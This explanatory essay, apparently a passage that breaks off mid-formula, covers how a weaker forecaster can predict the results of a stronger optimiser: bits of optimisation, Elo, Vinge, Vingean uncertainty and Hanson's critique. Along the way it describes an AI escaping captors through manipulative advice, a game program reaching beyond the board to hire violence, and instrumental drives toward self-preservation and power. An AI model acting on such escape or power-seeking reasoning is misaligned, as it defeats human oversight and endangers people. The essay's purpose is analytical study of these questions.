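# Forecasting the results of optimisation by systems more capable than the forecaster

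## The problem of forecasting a stronger optimiser

An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions or designs for ones that score well on some target. Chess engines, route planners and teams of engineers are all optimisers. A forecaster who can run the same search as an optimiser can predict its choices, given enough time. This stops working when the optimiser is more capable than the forecaster, because a forecaster who could predict exactly what it will do would already be as capable as it is. The problem is to work out what the less capable forecaster can still predict, and how confidently. Most writing on the problem comes from people concerned with artificial intelligence, but a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster faces it too.

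Stockfish is a free chess engine whose developers, announcing version 18, described it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. An amateur about to play it can predict that it will win, but not what its tenth move will be, or whether she will lose gradually in the endgame or to an attack she failed to see. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

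That game involves three separate questions: what the system aims at, which method it will pick, and what will result. The target is what the optimiser is actually steering towards, which may differ from what its makers intended. The method is the actions or design it picks, here a sequence of moves. The result is the state of affairs the method brings about, here a position in which the amateur has lost. She knows the target but not the method, yet she forecasts the result with near certainty.

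A forecast of this kind has content, even though it is vague about the steps leading to the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and his best guess at the next move would be the same for either man. His belief that Kasparov was the better player affected only the probability he gave to final positions that count as wins for Kasparov. There are a vast number of these positions, but many others would prove him wrong.

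The same essay gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport even though he can't predict any of the turns. He doesn't need a map or a starting address, but he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently, and knows the roads. If the friend secretly means to stop for lunch, or moved to the city last week, the forecast fails, and the individual turns would have given little warning. A forecast of the result therefore depends heavily on knowledge of the target and of the optimiser's ability, both of which need closer definition.

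### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to quantify an optimiser's ability without tracing how it reaches its result. The method ranks all possible outcomes by how well they meet the target, then divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the optimiser reached by the total number. This gives the probability that an outcome picked at random would do at least as well. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability. Where outcomes form a continuum, a measure over the space replaces the count.

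Suppose a courier firm's planner chooses among 1,024 routes. If it finds the fastest, only one route in 1,024 is as good, and since 1,024 is two to the tenth power, the planner has exerted ten bits of optimisation. If it finds the eighth fastest, eight routes in 1,024 are at least as good, which is one in 128, or seven bits. A route in the middle of the ranking counts as one bit. Each additional bit halves the share of routes that are at least as good as the one chosen. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) equates twenty bits with a target of about one in a million.

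A forecaster who expects seven bits of optimisation from the planner can predict that its route will be among the best eight. To identify those eight, however, she would have to rank the routes herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

One reader of the post objected to the measure by comparing two tasks, each of which requires an output of ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may match, so only two outputs qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant-sounding music file. Far more outputs qualify, so the bit count is lower, yet the music is plainly harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits look easy only because a human sees the short program that generates them, and that they would be the harder task for a searcher trying random strings. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means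 that bits measure only how rare a result is, not the time and computation spent finding it.

Another objection, from the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, matters more for forecasting. An AI whose only target is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss can exert at most about one bit of optimisation power, since about half of all outcomes already satisfy that target. This limit holds even if the AI vaporises the coin and then builds a shell around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. Bits measure only what the target is about. An optimiser with a modest score can still change a great deal that its target does not mention, and those changes are also part of the result.

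Using the measure also requires knowing the target. Stockfish's programmers chose its target, but in other cases the forecaster has to infer it from behaviour. This inference can mislead, because some target can be found to fit any behaviour. If a coin lands thirty times in a random-looking order, perhaps a mind wanted exactly that order. Yudkowsky's test is whether supposing an optimiser improves predictions. Some of the evidence is needed to establish that the optimiser exists, what its target is and how powerful it is, and the supposition must then make the remaining evidence more predictable. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, since "it always lands heads" is the shorter description and predicts just as well.

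Yudkowsky conceded that outside small formal problems nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, and offered them as an ideal for cruder measures to approximate.

### What a chess rating predicts

Chess has a cruder measure that works. The rating system that Arpad Elo devised gives each player a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers yields the stronger player's expected score:

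E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. When D is zero, the expected score E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 rating points, the exponent is −1, so E is 1 divided by 1.1, or 0.91. With a lead of 800, the exponent is −2, so E is 1 divided by 1.01, or 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 can mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the formula from odds. One player's odds of beating another are the first player's odds of beating a typical opponent divided by the second player's odds of beating that same opponent. Logarithms turn this division into a subtraction, so only the difference between ratings matters. Elo wanted a 200-point lead to represent a 75 per cent expected score, and the convenient divisor of 400 gives 76 per cent, which he accepted as near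 enough.

The formula is an approximation in practice as well. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a printed table, which lists 0.92 for leads of 392 to 411 points where the formula gives 0.91 (FIDE, 2023). In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) recalled that his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 had found results that did not follow FIDE's table. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players. It was largely accurate, although it does not account for the advantage of moving first, which he put at some 35 points, and the weaker player did slightly better than it predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900, however, the weaker engine did worse than predicted. Adjusting the formula to fit the weaker player's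 results in human games would therefore have made forecasts of engine games worse.

None of these errors would matter to the amateur. Ratings on engine lists come from games between engines, so she cannot simply subtract her own rating from Stockfish's, but Stockfish's lead is so large that an error of a hundred points in either direction barely changes the forecast. The formula lets her forecast the result from a single number, with no information about the method. The forecast applies only to games that both sides play by the rules, because the ratings are based on such games.

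### Rich domains

How much that last restriction matters depends on the domain, meaning the set of options open to the optimiser and the rules that govern their outcomes. A domain is rich, relative to a given forecaster, when its options are too many and too irregular for the forecaster to search, and the known rules do not firmly exclude the event in question.

Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. The board has only nine squares, so a patient person can work through every line of play and learn to force at least a draw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the game to show that superior intelligence sometimes gives no advantage, since even a perfect player can't beat a human who knows the basic strategy. A forecaster who knows that strategy can rule out a loss without knowing anything about her opponent.

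Chess on the board easily meets the first condition. Stockfish, on the fastest hardware, searches more than 500 million positions a second and still does not exhaust the game. Whether chess meets the second condition depends on the event. The rules allow the amateur to lose within thirty moves, and she cannot rule this out herself. But they do rule out a rook moving diagonally, or any result other than a win, a draw or a loss. She can therefore list every possible result, but nowhere near every method of reaching it.

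Suppose the chess engine is replaced by a player in a tournament hall who has money and hands, and who wants the official record to show a win. He could still play good moves, or he could choose moves that exploit his opponent's known weaknesses. He could also hum until she loses concentration, offer to lose to her next year if she loses now, drug her tea, shift a bishop while she is looking at the clock, bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that she appears to have cheated. The rules of chess forbid most of this but don't make it impossible, and a forecast based on ratings takes no account of any of it.

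The two games differ partly in their target and partly in how far the search reaches. Stockfish searches only over legal moves, so it cannot choose bribery however strong it becomes. For the player in the hall, a bribed referee serves the target as well as checkmate does. Arbital's own tic-tac-toe example comes with a similar warning. The human's draw is safe only so long as the program cannot, say, turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. The scenario is deliberately absurd, but the reasoning is sound. Every game runs on physical equipment, and a forecaster who treats the domain as narrow is assuming that the optimiser cannot affect that equipment or its surroundings.

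### Why a list of outcomes comes under strain

A standard forecast lists the outcomes that might occur and divides a total probability of one among them. This is adequate for chess on the board, but in a rich domain the list will have gaps. Such gaps are common in forecasting and often harmless. For example, an insurer can use an incomplete list of the causes of house fires because leaving a cause off the list does not make it more likely to start a fire.

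A nearly complete list of the possible outcomes can still be a poor guide to what a search will find. Suppose that a tournament offers 1,000 workable ways to cheat and that the organiser has thought of 990 of them. A cheat who picks a way at random has a one per cent chance of using an unlisted one. The chance is about the same for a cheat who picks the most effective way, provided the ten omissions are no better than the rest. But if the organiser blocks all 990, a cheat who keeps searching will either find one of the ten or fail. The risk then depends on how good the search is, and the organiser's 99 per cent coverage is no longer a guide to it. Past experience may not help either, if earlier cheats were less able and never found any of the ten.

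A more capable optimiser makes the list less reliable even when nobody blocks any options, because the proviso about omissions becomes doubtful. The options a forecaster fails to list tend to be those that take more skill or knowledge to find, and some may be much better than any she could have thought of. She will therefore tend to underestimate how well the optimiser does. *Optimization* similarly argues that an observer judging the plans of a mind with a more accurate picture of the world will underestimate that mind's power, and that the main sign of this will be plans that keep turning out better than the observer expected.

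People who accept all of this still hold five different views on what a forecaster should do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge held that prediction fails once intelligences greater than our own exist. The most demanding form of this view, strong uncontainability, adds that a forecaster might not recognise the winning solution as one that works even if she saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky holds that results are easier to predict than methods, so a forecaster can become more confident in the outcome while becoming less confident in the next action, a state known as Vingean uncertainty. A third view is that trends and hard limits are enough, since a forecaster can extend measured rates of progress and rule out what physics or mathematics forbids without modelling the optimiser's choices. A fourth is that she should reserve some probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth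 is something she has not listed. Opponents of this fourth view hold that nobody can justify a definite probability for outcomes nobody has thought of, and that a sound plan has to manage without one.

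## The view that prediction breaks down

Vernor Vinge published an early story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966. He thought its sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, would be more important, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell's point was that a novelist can write that a character is brilliant and that her plan succeeded, but he has to devise the plan himself. He can spend a month on a thought that takes the character a second, or invent the answer first and the problem afterwards, but neither method gives him a plan he was incapable of devising. Vinge came to think that forecasters face the same difficulty, because engineers would eventually use technology to raise intelligence.

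### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, after the mathematical term for a place where a smooth, simple model fails, and described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

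Part of Vinge's argument concerns speed. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected that machines running such simulations even faster would produce, within a century, developments that people had thought were a million years away. Forecasting the next few decades would then be as hard as forecasting the remote future is now.

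Vinge also distinguished two kinds of greater intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running on faster hardware. He thought even this would be hard to confine, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each minute of the masters' time would give the prisoner almost two years to devise helpful-looking advice that would set him free. Given long enough, the masters could have had any of the prisoner's thoughts themselves. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought that extra time does not make up for. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

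The best general argument for this view is that methods of forecasting technology rely on a historical record in which human minds produced every invention. If a different kind of mind takes over the inventing, the forecaster loses her reason to expect the old regularities to continue. Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future.

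Vinge made some predictions about what would follow the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also listed human extinction as a possibility. But he said he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

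### The copying argument

The nearest thing to a proof that a stronger mind is unpredictable is an argument about copying. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names the conclusion after Vinge. For chess, the steps are these:

1. Suppose that a forecaster can predict the exact move a stronger player would make in any position.
2. Whenever it is her turn in a game of her own, she can work out what the stronger player would do there and make that move.
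3. She then plays exactly as the stronger player would, so she does as well against any opponent.
4. She is therefore as good as the stronger player, which contradicts the assumption that the other player is stronger.
5. So she cannot predict the stronger player's exact move in every position.

Arbital restricts the principle to domains too complicated to play perfectly. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be stronger than a forecaster who already plays perfectly. Arbital also restricts it to prediction without a machine's help. A programmer who writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its moves in her head, but she can run it to see them.

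In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the argument from chess to everything a superintelligence might do. He defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. His proof takes the same steps as the chess argument. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

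He proposed to measure the amount of unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between what a forecaster believes before an observation and what she believes after it. In its usual form, for hypotheses h and an observation d, the measure is

S = Σ P(h|d) × log₂( P(h|d) / P(h) )

where P(h) is her probability for a hypothesis beforehand and P(h|d) is her probability for it afterwards. Suppose an amateur playing online thinks it equally likely that her opponent is a club player or a concealed engine. After one strange and powerful move she is 90 per cent sure that it is an engine. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits.

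The measure usefully separates surprise from noise. Any particular run of thirty coin tosses is very improbable, but it produces no surprise if it leaves the observer's beliefs unchanged. Because the score reflects only changes in belief about the hypotheses the observer is tracking, it is a doubtful measure of how unpredictable an agent's actions are. If the amateur had been certain from the start that she was facing an engine, the same move would have scored zero on this pair of hypotheses, although she would have been no better at predicting it.

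Yampolskiy also suggested, as a simple heuristic, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. He gave no data for this, and tic-tac-toe is a counterexample because even a large gap produces no surprise in that game.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is milder than the paper's title. He wrote that unpredictability limits statistical prediction but does not prevent it from doing better than chance. He cited the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose exact course can be found only by running them step by step. They showed that some of these processes become predictable if small-scale detail is ignored. Yampolskiy concluded that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but that people can still make it safer because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

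### What the copying argument leaves open

The copying argument is sound for exact prediction in every position. A forecaster can do much less than that and still be useful.

A chess player can predict some of the moves of a much stronger engine. When a player in check has only one legal reply, a beginner can predict it as well as a grandmaster can. The weaker player may even predict most of the engine's moves. If she would have found 36 of its 40 moves in a game but blundered on the other four, she has predicted 90 per cent of its play, yet she would have lost if she had played in its place.

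An experienced club player may also be confident that the engine will choose one of five moves. She can't use this prediction to play as well as the engine, because she has to play a single move, and the engine's advantage is in choosing the right one of the five.

The argument also does not apply to predictions of results. An amateur can know that the engine will win without playing any better, because knowing this does not tell them which moves to make. The argument therefore allows for Vingean uncertainty, in which a forecaster is unsure of a system's exact actions but confident of their outcome.

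The argument also assumes that a forecaster who can predict a move can play it in time. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry points out that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations on paper, given an unfeasible amount of time. A single second of Stockfish's search, at 500 million positions, would take a person examining one position a second nearly sixteen years without sleep. Her prediction would be correct, but she would have lost on time long before she could use it. The argument therefore rules out only predictions that arrive early enough to act on.

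Using chess as the example also assumes that anyone who can predict an action can perform it, as is true of chess moves. A tennis spectator may correctly predict that a champion will serve wide to the backhand, but she still can't hit the serve. If an optimiser's advantage lies in speed, money or access to equipment, a forecaster with none of these might predict its every action without becoming its equal. Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could predict a system's decisions would be as smart as the system, so his proof applies only where the system's advantage lies in choosing well.

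None of this helps a forecaster who needs to know the exact plan, for instance to block it. But the argument does not show that prediction breaks down entirely, because a defender of that view must also show that the forecaster cannot predict ranges or results.

### Solutions a forecaster would not recognise

Strong uncontainability comes closer to showing this. In the standard illustration, someone from the tenth century tries to predict how a person from the twentieth would cool a house. He could suggest sensible answers, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but he would not think of air conditioning. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, which heats it. The fluid releases that heat outdoors, then expands and cools so that it can absorb heat from the room. Even with an exact blueprint, the tenth-century person would have no reason to expect the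 machine to cool anything until somebody told him how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a motor.

Chess moves are different because an amateur who doesn't understand Stockfish's winning move still knows all the rules that make it win, and could check it with enough time. The man from the tenth century could study the blueprint for the rest of his life without understanding it any better, because he lacks facts about the world. A forecaster in his position gains little from inspecting an optimiser's plans before it acts, because she would judge the plan that works to be useless or harmless.

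He might still predict the result, a cool house, if he trusted that the visitor wanted one and knew how to get it. But the amateur at the chessboard knows that the rules allow her opponent to win, whereas he doesn't know whether a room can be cold in August and might reasonably call it impossible. Strong uncontainability therefore threatens forecasts of results wherever forecasters are unsure what is attainable. It also means that they can't list the side effects of a method they don't understand.

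Its defenders offer two main arguments. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, because it is very complicated and the known ways of exploiting it were often surprising when discovered. The second argument is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they were the same species as the people who lived in it. Every generation before ours lacked important facts about the world, so ours probably does too.

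The historical argument is good evidence that people cannot recognise solutions that depend on knowledge they lack. It is weaker evidence about the effect of greater ability, because people in the twentieth century had inherited the results of centuries of experiment, not more capable minds. Applying the argument to a more capable optimiser requires the further assumption that it could discover important new facts quickly, either by experiment or by learning more from existing data.

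The fact that people know some domains very well counts against strong uncontainability. Chemists have measured chemical reactions with great precision and can explain them by the underlying physics. Reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the atomic nucleus, which determines whether an atom is lead or gold. So it is reasonable to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. This rules out one method of getting gold but not the result, because an optimiser could still buy or steal it.

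A weaker argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in so large and old a universe. If sufficiently capable agents could travel faster than light to places they had never visited, civilisations from much farther away could have reached us, and their absence would be harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence that even the most powerful agents cannot do this, but it is weak evidence because it has other possible explanations. Vinge himself thought in 1998 that a tendency of intelligent species to destroy themselves would explain it better.

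The claim that prediction breaks down is most plausible when made about one domain at a time. It fails for tic-tac-toe, for example, so a forecaster has to ask how well she knows the domain in which the optimiser is acting.

### Hanson's reply

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* introduces the exchange.

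Hanson had been pressing the question on the list since July. In posts headed *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked one believer in the wall whether he meant that a forecast of the year 2098 made in 1998 would on average be no more accurate than one made in 1898. Eugene Leitl, a list member, had claimed that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied in another post that "a vast region of predictability" lies between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Leitl's claim leaves out this middle ground, as does the step from the copying argument to the opaque wall, so Hanson's answer applies to both.

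Hanson thought that social science could fill in some of that region. He suggested that greater intelligence changes an agent's tactics, as it learns what its actions lead to, but hardly changes its basic purposes. If so, a forecaster who knows those purposes can still predict some of the future. When another participant, John Clark, excused loose talk about society on the ground that nobody knows much about social science, Hanson (1998), in *Re: A biological singularity?*, replied that Clark was using this belief to avoid defending his own claim that the world would change beyond recognition within a twenty-year period.

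In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and tested this against economic history. He argued that growth had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, though human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the following century without much increase in growth. Hal Finney objected that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson replied that even if total computing power were what counted, and kept growing at its current rate, the doubling time would be perhaps two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41 per cent a year, so Hanson's method could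 narrow the possibilities but still left in some very strange ones.

Much of the remaining dispute was about analogies. Vinge had compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and so could grasp the general nature of a more capable mind. When someone else compared us to children trying to understand adults, Hanson pointed out that nearly all children succeed. But they succeed by growing up, which a forecaster whose abilities stay the same cannot do.

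Finney found some comfort even in comparing humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids large animals, which helps it escape a person trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches do even better. By analogy, humans could predict posthuman behaviour that fits into human terms. But avoiding large animals doesn't help the butterfly anticipate a road across its meadow, and the changes that matter most to the forecaster may be similarly hard to anticipate.

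Vinge softened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about general understanding, and said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in the milder wording. That wording doesn't specify how much less understandable the progress would be, or in which respects.

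## The view that results are easier to predict than methods

Yudkowsky's view is more specific than Vinge's softened claim. He holds that as an optimiser becomes more capable, a forecaster should grow less sure of the optimiser's next action and more sure of the result. Arbital presents this concept, known as Vingean uncertainty, as a rejection of the idea that people can know nothing about minds more capable than their own.

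Yudkowsky developed the idea in two blog posts. *Belief in Intelligence* uses the example of a drive to the airport. *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) is about the surprise that a capable agent produces, which he described as "not at all like noise or randomness".

### Predicting the end without the steps

Most forecasts of physical systems run forward from the present. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from their current positions and calculating their motion step by step. Sometimes a shortcut makes it possible to skip the steps. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even. The same shortcut also gives the coin's face after 37 minutes. The passenger's forecast, by contrast, gives the arrival but none of the turns on the way, which Yudkowsky found remarkable.

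A reader who knew control theory replied that this was not strange. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat switches the heating on and off to cancel out those disturbances, which makes the temperature easy to predict and the switching hard to predict. If the heater were on a fixed timer instead, he could predict when it would come on but not how warm the room would be.

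The thermostat also shows that results can be easier to predict than methods even when the system is no more intelligent than the forecaster. The system only has to adjust its actions reliably to reach a target. A more intelligent system can overcome a wider range of disturbances, including deliberate opposition.

Another reader asked whether gravity deserved the same credit, since a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine. One answer was that a forecaster can predict this without referring to a goal. If she knows the chances of the ball bouncing left or right at each bumper, she can calculate that it will reach the bottom. She can't predict who will win Kasparov's game in the same way from the chances of each move he might make, because she also needs to know that he is trying to win.

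### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes this point with a thought experiment. A forecaster playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves in every position. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents in every position, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

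Her probabilities may even be perfectly calibrated, meaning that moves she rates at 5 per cent occur 5 per cent of the time. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, she can guarantee this by giving each one 5 per cent. But a RandomBlue built on those numbers would choose every legal move with equal probability, so good calibration about moves is compatible with any level of play.

The two expectations can differ because the forecaster doesn't know how good each move is. The rules of chess determine what every move is worth, but she can't calculate it. Deep Blue chooses according to what the moves are worth, as far as it can tell, while RandomBlue's choice depends only on her opinion of them. She therefore learns something about the position from a move by Deep Blue, but nothing from the same move by RandomBlue.

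Arbital concludes that if Deep Blue plays a move that a human chess player thought unlikely, she should expect the rest of the game to go worse for her than she had thought, because the move probably has an advantage she missed. If RandomBlue, which chooses its moves by lottery, plays an unlikely move, she should expect to win sooner, because the move is probably bad.

### The same choice in numbers

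Suppose a position offers only two moves. The forecaster rates move A at 50 points and move B at 30. The engine's estimates, assumed for simplicity to be exactly right, differ from hers by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 points.

The engine plays B when B is really worth more than A. She estimates that B is worth 20 points less than A, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21.2. B is therefore worth more only if her estimate is wrong by more than 20/21.2, or 0.94, standard deviations in B's favour, which has a probability of about 17 per cent. The random player, using her probabilities, also plays B 17 per cent of the time.

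| | Engine | Random player |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing B | 17% | 17% |
| Average worth of A when played | 53 | 50 |
| Average worth of B when played | 46 | 30 |
| Average worth of the move played | 52 | 46.5 |

When the random player picks B, B is worth 30 on average, as the forecaster expected. When the engine picks B, B is worth about 46 on average and A only about 34. The random player's overall average is 0.83 × 50 + 0.17 × 30, or 46.5. The engine's average is about 52, which is higher by 21.2 × 0.256, where 0.256 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.94. If the forecaster played, she would always choose A and average 50, so the engine gains about two points a turn on her and more than five on the random player. These gains would add up over forty moves.

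These numbers support the contrast between the two opponents, but not everything Arbital infers from it. Before the engine moves, the forecaster expects its move to be worth 52. After it plays B, she should expect only 46. The engine's choice should raise her estimate of B, but it should lower her estimate of the engine's prospects, because it is also evidence that A was a worse move than it looked.

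Arbital's inference does hold if she understands A well and B badly. Suppose A is certainly worth 50 and only her estimate of B is uncertain, with the same standard deviation of 15. The engine now plays B about 9 per cent of the time, and B is then worth 57 on average, compared with the 51 or so that she expected from the engine's move beforehand. A beginner facing an unexplained queen sacrifice is probably in this situation, since the sacrifice is the move she understands least. But if the engine rejects a player's favourite move because it contains a blunder she overlooked, she learns little about how brilliant the alternative was.

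### How often strong players choose the same move

Real games give some idea of how poor forecasts of the method are. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) compared chess engines with people playing on the website Lichess. They took 10,000 games from each of nine bands of player ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions in each band, and for each position they checked whether the engine would have made the person's move.

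Versions of Stockfish chose the same move as the human player between 33 and 41 per cent of the time. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched the human move 46 per cent of the time at most. The researchers wanted to use engines to predict people, but the rate of agreement is the same in both directions. A player who guessed that Stockfish would choose her own move in these positions would therefore have been right 33 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the version.

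Human weakness was only part of the reason for this. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the test agreed on a move in 47 per cent of positions. A position often has several good moves, so two excellent players can choose differently without either making a mistake.

The figures are historical because Stockfish has become much stronger since 2020, and the researchers also limited how far ahead it could search. But within their test, greater strength made little difference to how often the engine matched human moves. Three of the deeper-searching versions had almost identical match rates although they differed considerably in playing strength, and the version that looked only one step ahead matched more often than one that looked five steps ahead. How often an engine's moves agree with a player's would therefore tell her little about how badly she would lose to it.

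The result is easier to predict. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, estimated their own chance of beating Stockfish in a normal game at 1 in 1.3 million. In Elo's formula, an expected score that small corresponds to a rating gap of about 2,450 points. No one has tested the formula across so large a gap, and titotal thought that the real chance was even lower and would depend on stumbling on a bug in the program. By comparison, someone who guesses each move correctly 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, has about one chance in eight thousand trillion of guessing forty in a row.

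### What the forecast needs

As with the drive to the airport, the forecaster needs to know what the system is aiming for. If someone had secretly reversed the criterion Deep Blue used to choose its moves, it would have applied the same ability to losing, so a loss would have been the safer prediction.

The forecaster also needs good evidence that the optimiser is superior in the domain in question, and superior to whatever opposes it. Unpredictable moves don't show this. Arbital points out that a system less competent than people overall can still produce strategies nobody expects, by searching a part of the options that people handle badly. A beginner's moves may also baffle a grandmaster. When two equally strong chess engines play each other, an amateur can't predict the moves or the winner, even though both engines are far more capable than she is.

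Superiority in one domain may not carry over to another. A novice who can't predict a chess program's moves still knows that it won't tip the board over, and she is as confident that she can unplug the computer as she is that she will lose the game. The forecast therefore has to specify where the contest takes place, and a forecaster can easily get that wrong, as the example of the player in the tournament hall shows.

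The domain must also leave room for skill to affect the result. Greater skill gives no advantage in tic-tac-toe against a player who knows the basic strategy, or in a fair lottery where players choose their numbers before the draw. Chess leaves a lot of room for skill, because the players control everything that happens on the board and most of them play far from perfectly.

The view applies only when these conditions hold, so a forecaster who doubts one of them should be less confident in the forecast. If a passenger thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her driver has misunderstood which airport she wants, she shouldn't be more than about 80 per cent sure of catching her flight, however well he drives.

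### What happens along the way

Even when all the conditions hold, the forecast covers only the feature of the world that the system is targeting. In chess, only the result of the game matters, but in other domains the features outside the target may matter more than the target.

Yampolskiy argued that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. But an optimiser doesn't choose its path at random, so the proportion of bad paths doesn't show how likely it is to take one. Most conceivable routes to an airport cross somebody's garden, but the passenger's friend stays on the road because he also wants to avoid damage, injury and arrest. She can rely on him to avoid these because his goals include much more than arriving on time.

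If the target leaves something out, the proportion of bad paths can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the courier firm's planner has 1,024 routes, of which about one in ten passes a primary school. The lane by the school is a good short cut, so seven of the eight fastest routes use it. A planner that picked from all the routes at random would send vans past the school about 10 per cent of the time. One that picked at random from the eight fastest would do so 87.5 per cent of the time. A manager who knows that the planner has improved can correctly predict faster deliveries. But if she estimates the traffic outside the school from the average route, her estimate will be about right for the random planner and far too low for the better one.

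The forecaster could correct this by studying the fast routes, but in a rich domain she can't find them. The methods that serve the target best may also have side effects she has never considered. Vingean uncertainty justifies confidence about the target, but she needs separate arguments for predictions about anything else, including these side effects.

### When the target is unknown

Some of that argument works even if the forecaster doesn't know the target. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They don't know its purpose, but they notice hard metal pipes, which keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry energy efficiently. They could reasonably conclude that someone very capable designed the machine, because rigid pipes and efficient cables are useful for many purposes.

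Instrumental convergence is the corresponding claim about agents, that the same intermediate steps are useful for a wide range of goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources. Similarly, if a chess player had some private aim, such as getting a particular pawn to the far side of the board, an observer could still guess that he would usually protect his queen. He would sometimes sacrifice it, depending on his aim.

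Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a version of this. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and always makes the choices that maximise its total reward. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. They defined the power of a state s by averaging over many possible reward functions:

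POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

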